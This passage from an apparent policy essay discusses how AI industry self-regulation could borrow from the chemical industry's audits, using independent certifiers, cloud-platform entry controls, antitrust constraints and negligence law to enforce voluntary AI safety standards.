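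The chemical distributors expelled nine firms for refusing an audit, a violation that nobody can hide. In the example, a penalty just above $30 million would be enough if detection were certain. The manufacturers' association also chose a visible violation when it tightened its rules. According to von Knebel, it announced in 2003 that members could be removed for failing to complete certification on time. An AI body could likewise begin by penalising developers that miss an audit, refuse an interview or fail to repair a known fault by a deadline, because carelessness would be much harder to prove.

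An AI auditor could also publish how many inspections it made, how many faults it found and how quickly developers repaired them, which would make an absence of penalties easier to interpret. It could also test its inspectors by having a regulator plant, say, 20 harmless faults in a developer's systems. If the inspectors found 18, outsiders could reasonably trust a clean report, but if they found two, outsiders could learn very little from a decade without penalties.

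### Who can be trusted to verify

Ansari argued in September 2026 that some forms of verification need an authority that developers do not control. He rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use, such as checking who customers are, limiting what agents may do and proving which model produced an answer. He then assessed how useful each would be under four arrangements: national regulation, international agreement, industry self-regulation and control by cloud platforms. He judged only three of the 80 combinations structurally impossible, all under self-regulation.

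All three use hardware or cryptography to prove what a developer's computers did. A chip might, for example, produce a signed record that a developer had run the approved version of a model. The signature can show that the record has not changed since the chip signed it, but the record is convincing only if readers trust whoever vouches for the signature. The technology can't make that party independent, so if the developers set the standard and vouch for the signature themselves, outsiders still have to take their word.

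This conclusion depends partly on Ansari's definition of "self-regulation", which covers only arrangements without an independent certifier. He says that an industry group with accredited laboratories or independent auditors would fall outside the definition and might do better. His argument therefore supports an independent certifier, but not necessarily a government one. He also made these ratings himself, and no second person checked them.

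Responsible Care's outside auditors were only partly independent, because the companies chose them and the trade association influenced the rules. The Standards Authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could have the same weakness. It would be more independent if the founders could not dismiss the people who accredit auditors, and if it were funded by a fixed levy that a developer could not withhold after a bad report.

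Independence also helps with antitrust law. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* explains that American courts usually treat a boycott by competitors as illegal without weighing its benefits, and that an agreement not to make certain products can count as a boycott. A joint promise by developers to withhold a dangerous kind of model could therefore be ruled illegal. Some Supreme Court opinions suggest that courts might treat professional self-regulation more leniently and weigh its effects on competition. Developers would probably be safer agreeing to publish audit results and letting each customer or regulator decide how to respond.

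Independent checks have more power behind them than they did in April, when *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) appeared. It argued that developers define safety, test themselves and interpret the results, and that no institution could compel them to change, delay or withdraw a model. That is no longer true in Europe, but it still describes most of what happens in the United States.

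Cloud platforms might control entry without a new law. Ansari considers them the strongest of his four arrangements because they handle every request to the models they host and can cut off a developer or a customer. Google's cloud service, for example, requires 60 days of logs for certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's. A platform could also require a recent independent audit, as some chemical buyers required their suppliers to hold ISO 14001 certification. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon run the main platforms and also develop models, so they could use such a rule against competitors. The rule would also not cover models that people run on their own computers.

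### Voluntary standards in court

A voluntary standard can acquire some legal force in the United States through negligence law. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it did not take reasonable care, and courts can decide that an industry's usual practice was not careful enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most other tugs lacked them too.

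By the same reasoning, a court could compare an AI developer's conduct with the risk management framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. The framework is voluntary, but it could help a victim show what a reasonable developer would have done, so lawsuits could provide some enforcement of voluntary standards.

In the example, the developer gains $30 million by cutting corners that raise the risk of an accident by one percentage point. Lawsuits would cancel this gain if they added $3 billion to the developer's costs from an accident, because 1% of $3 billion is $30 million. If victims won only half of their cases, the damages would have to be $6 billion. A large accident could conceivably lead to damages that high, but a developer might not expect to lose in court, especially if victims could not prove that its shortcut had caused the harm.

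Compliance is also easier to check when the standard is specific. A developer required to "manage risk appropriately" can produce a thick file of procedures, much as a chemical company could for its auditors. But if the standard requires a working monitor in every environment where agents run code, a victim's lawyer can check whether there was one. Developers that help write the standards may prefer the vaguer version for that reason.

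Following a standard can also protect a company from lawsuits. Von Knebel reports that the government recognised the chemical industry's Security Code as an anti-terrorism technology, which shielded companies that followed it from liability for losses in an attack. California considered a weaker protection for developers with certified AI models but left it out of its final law.
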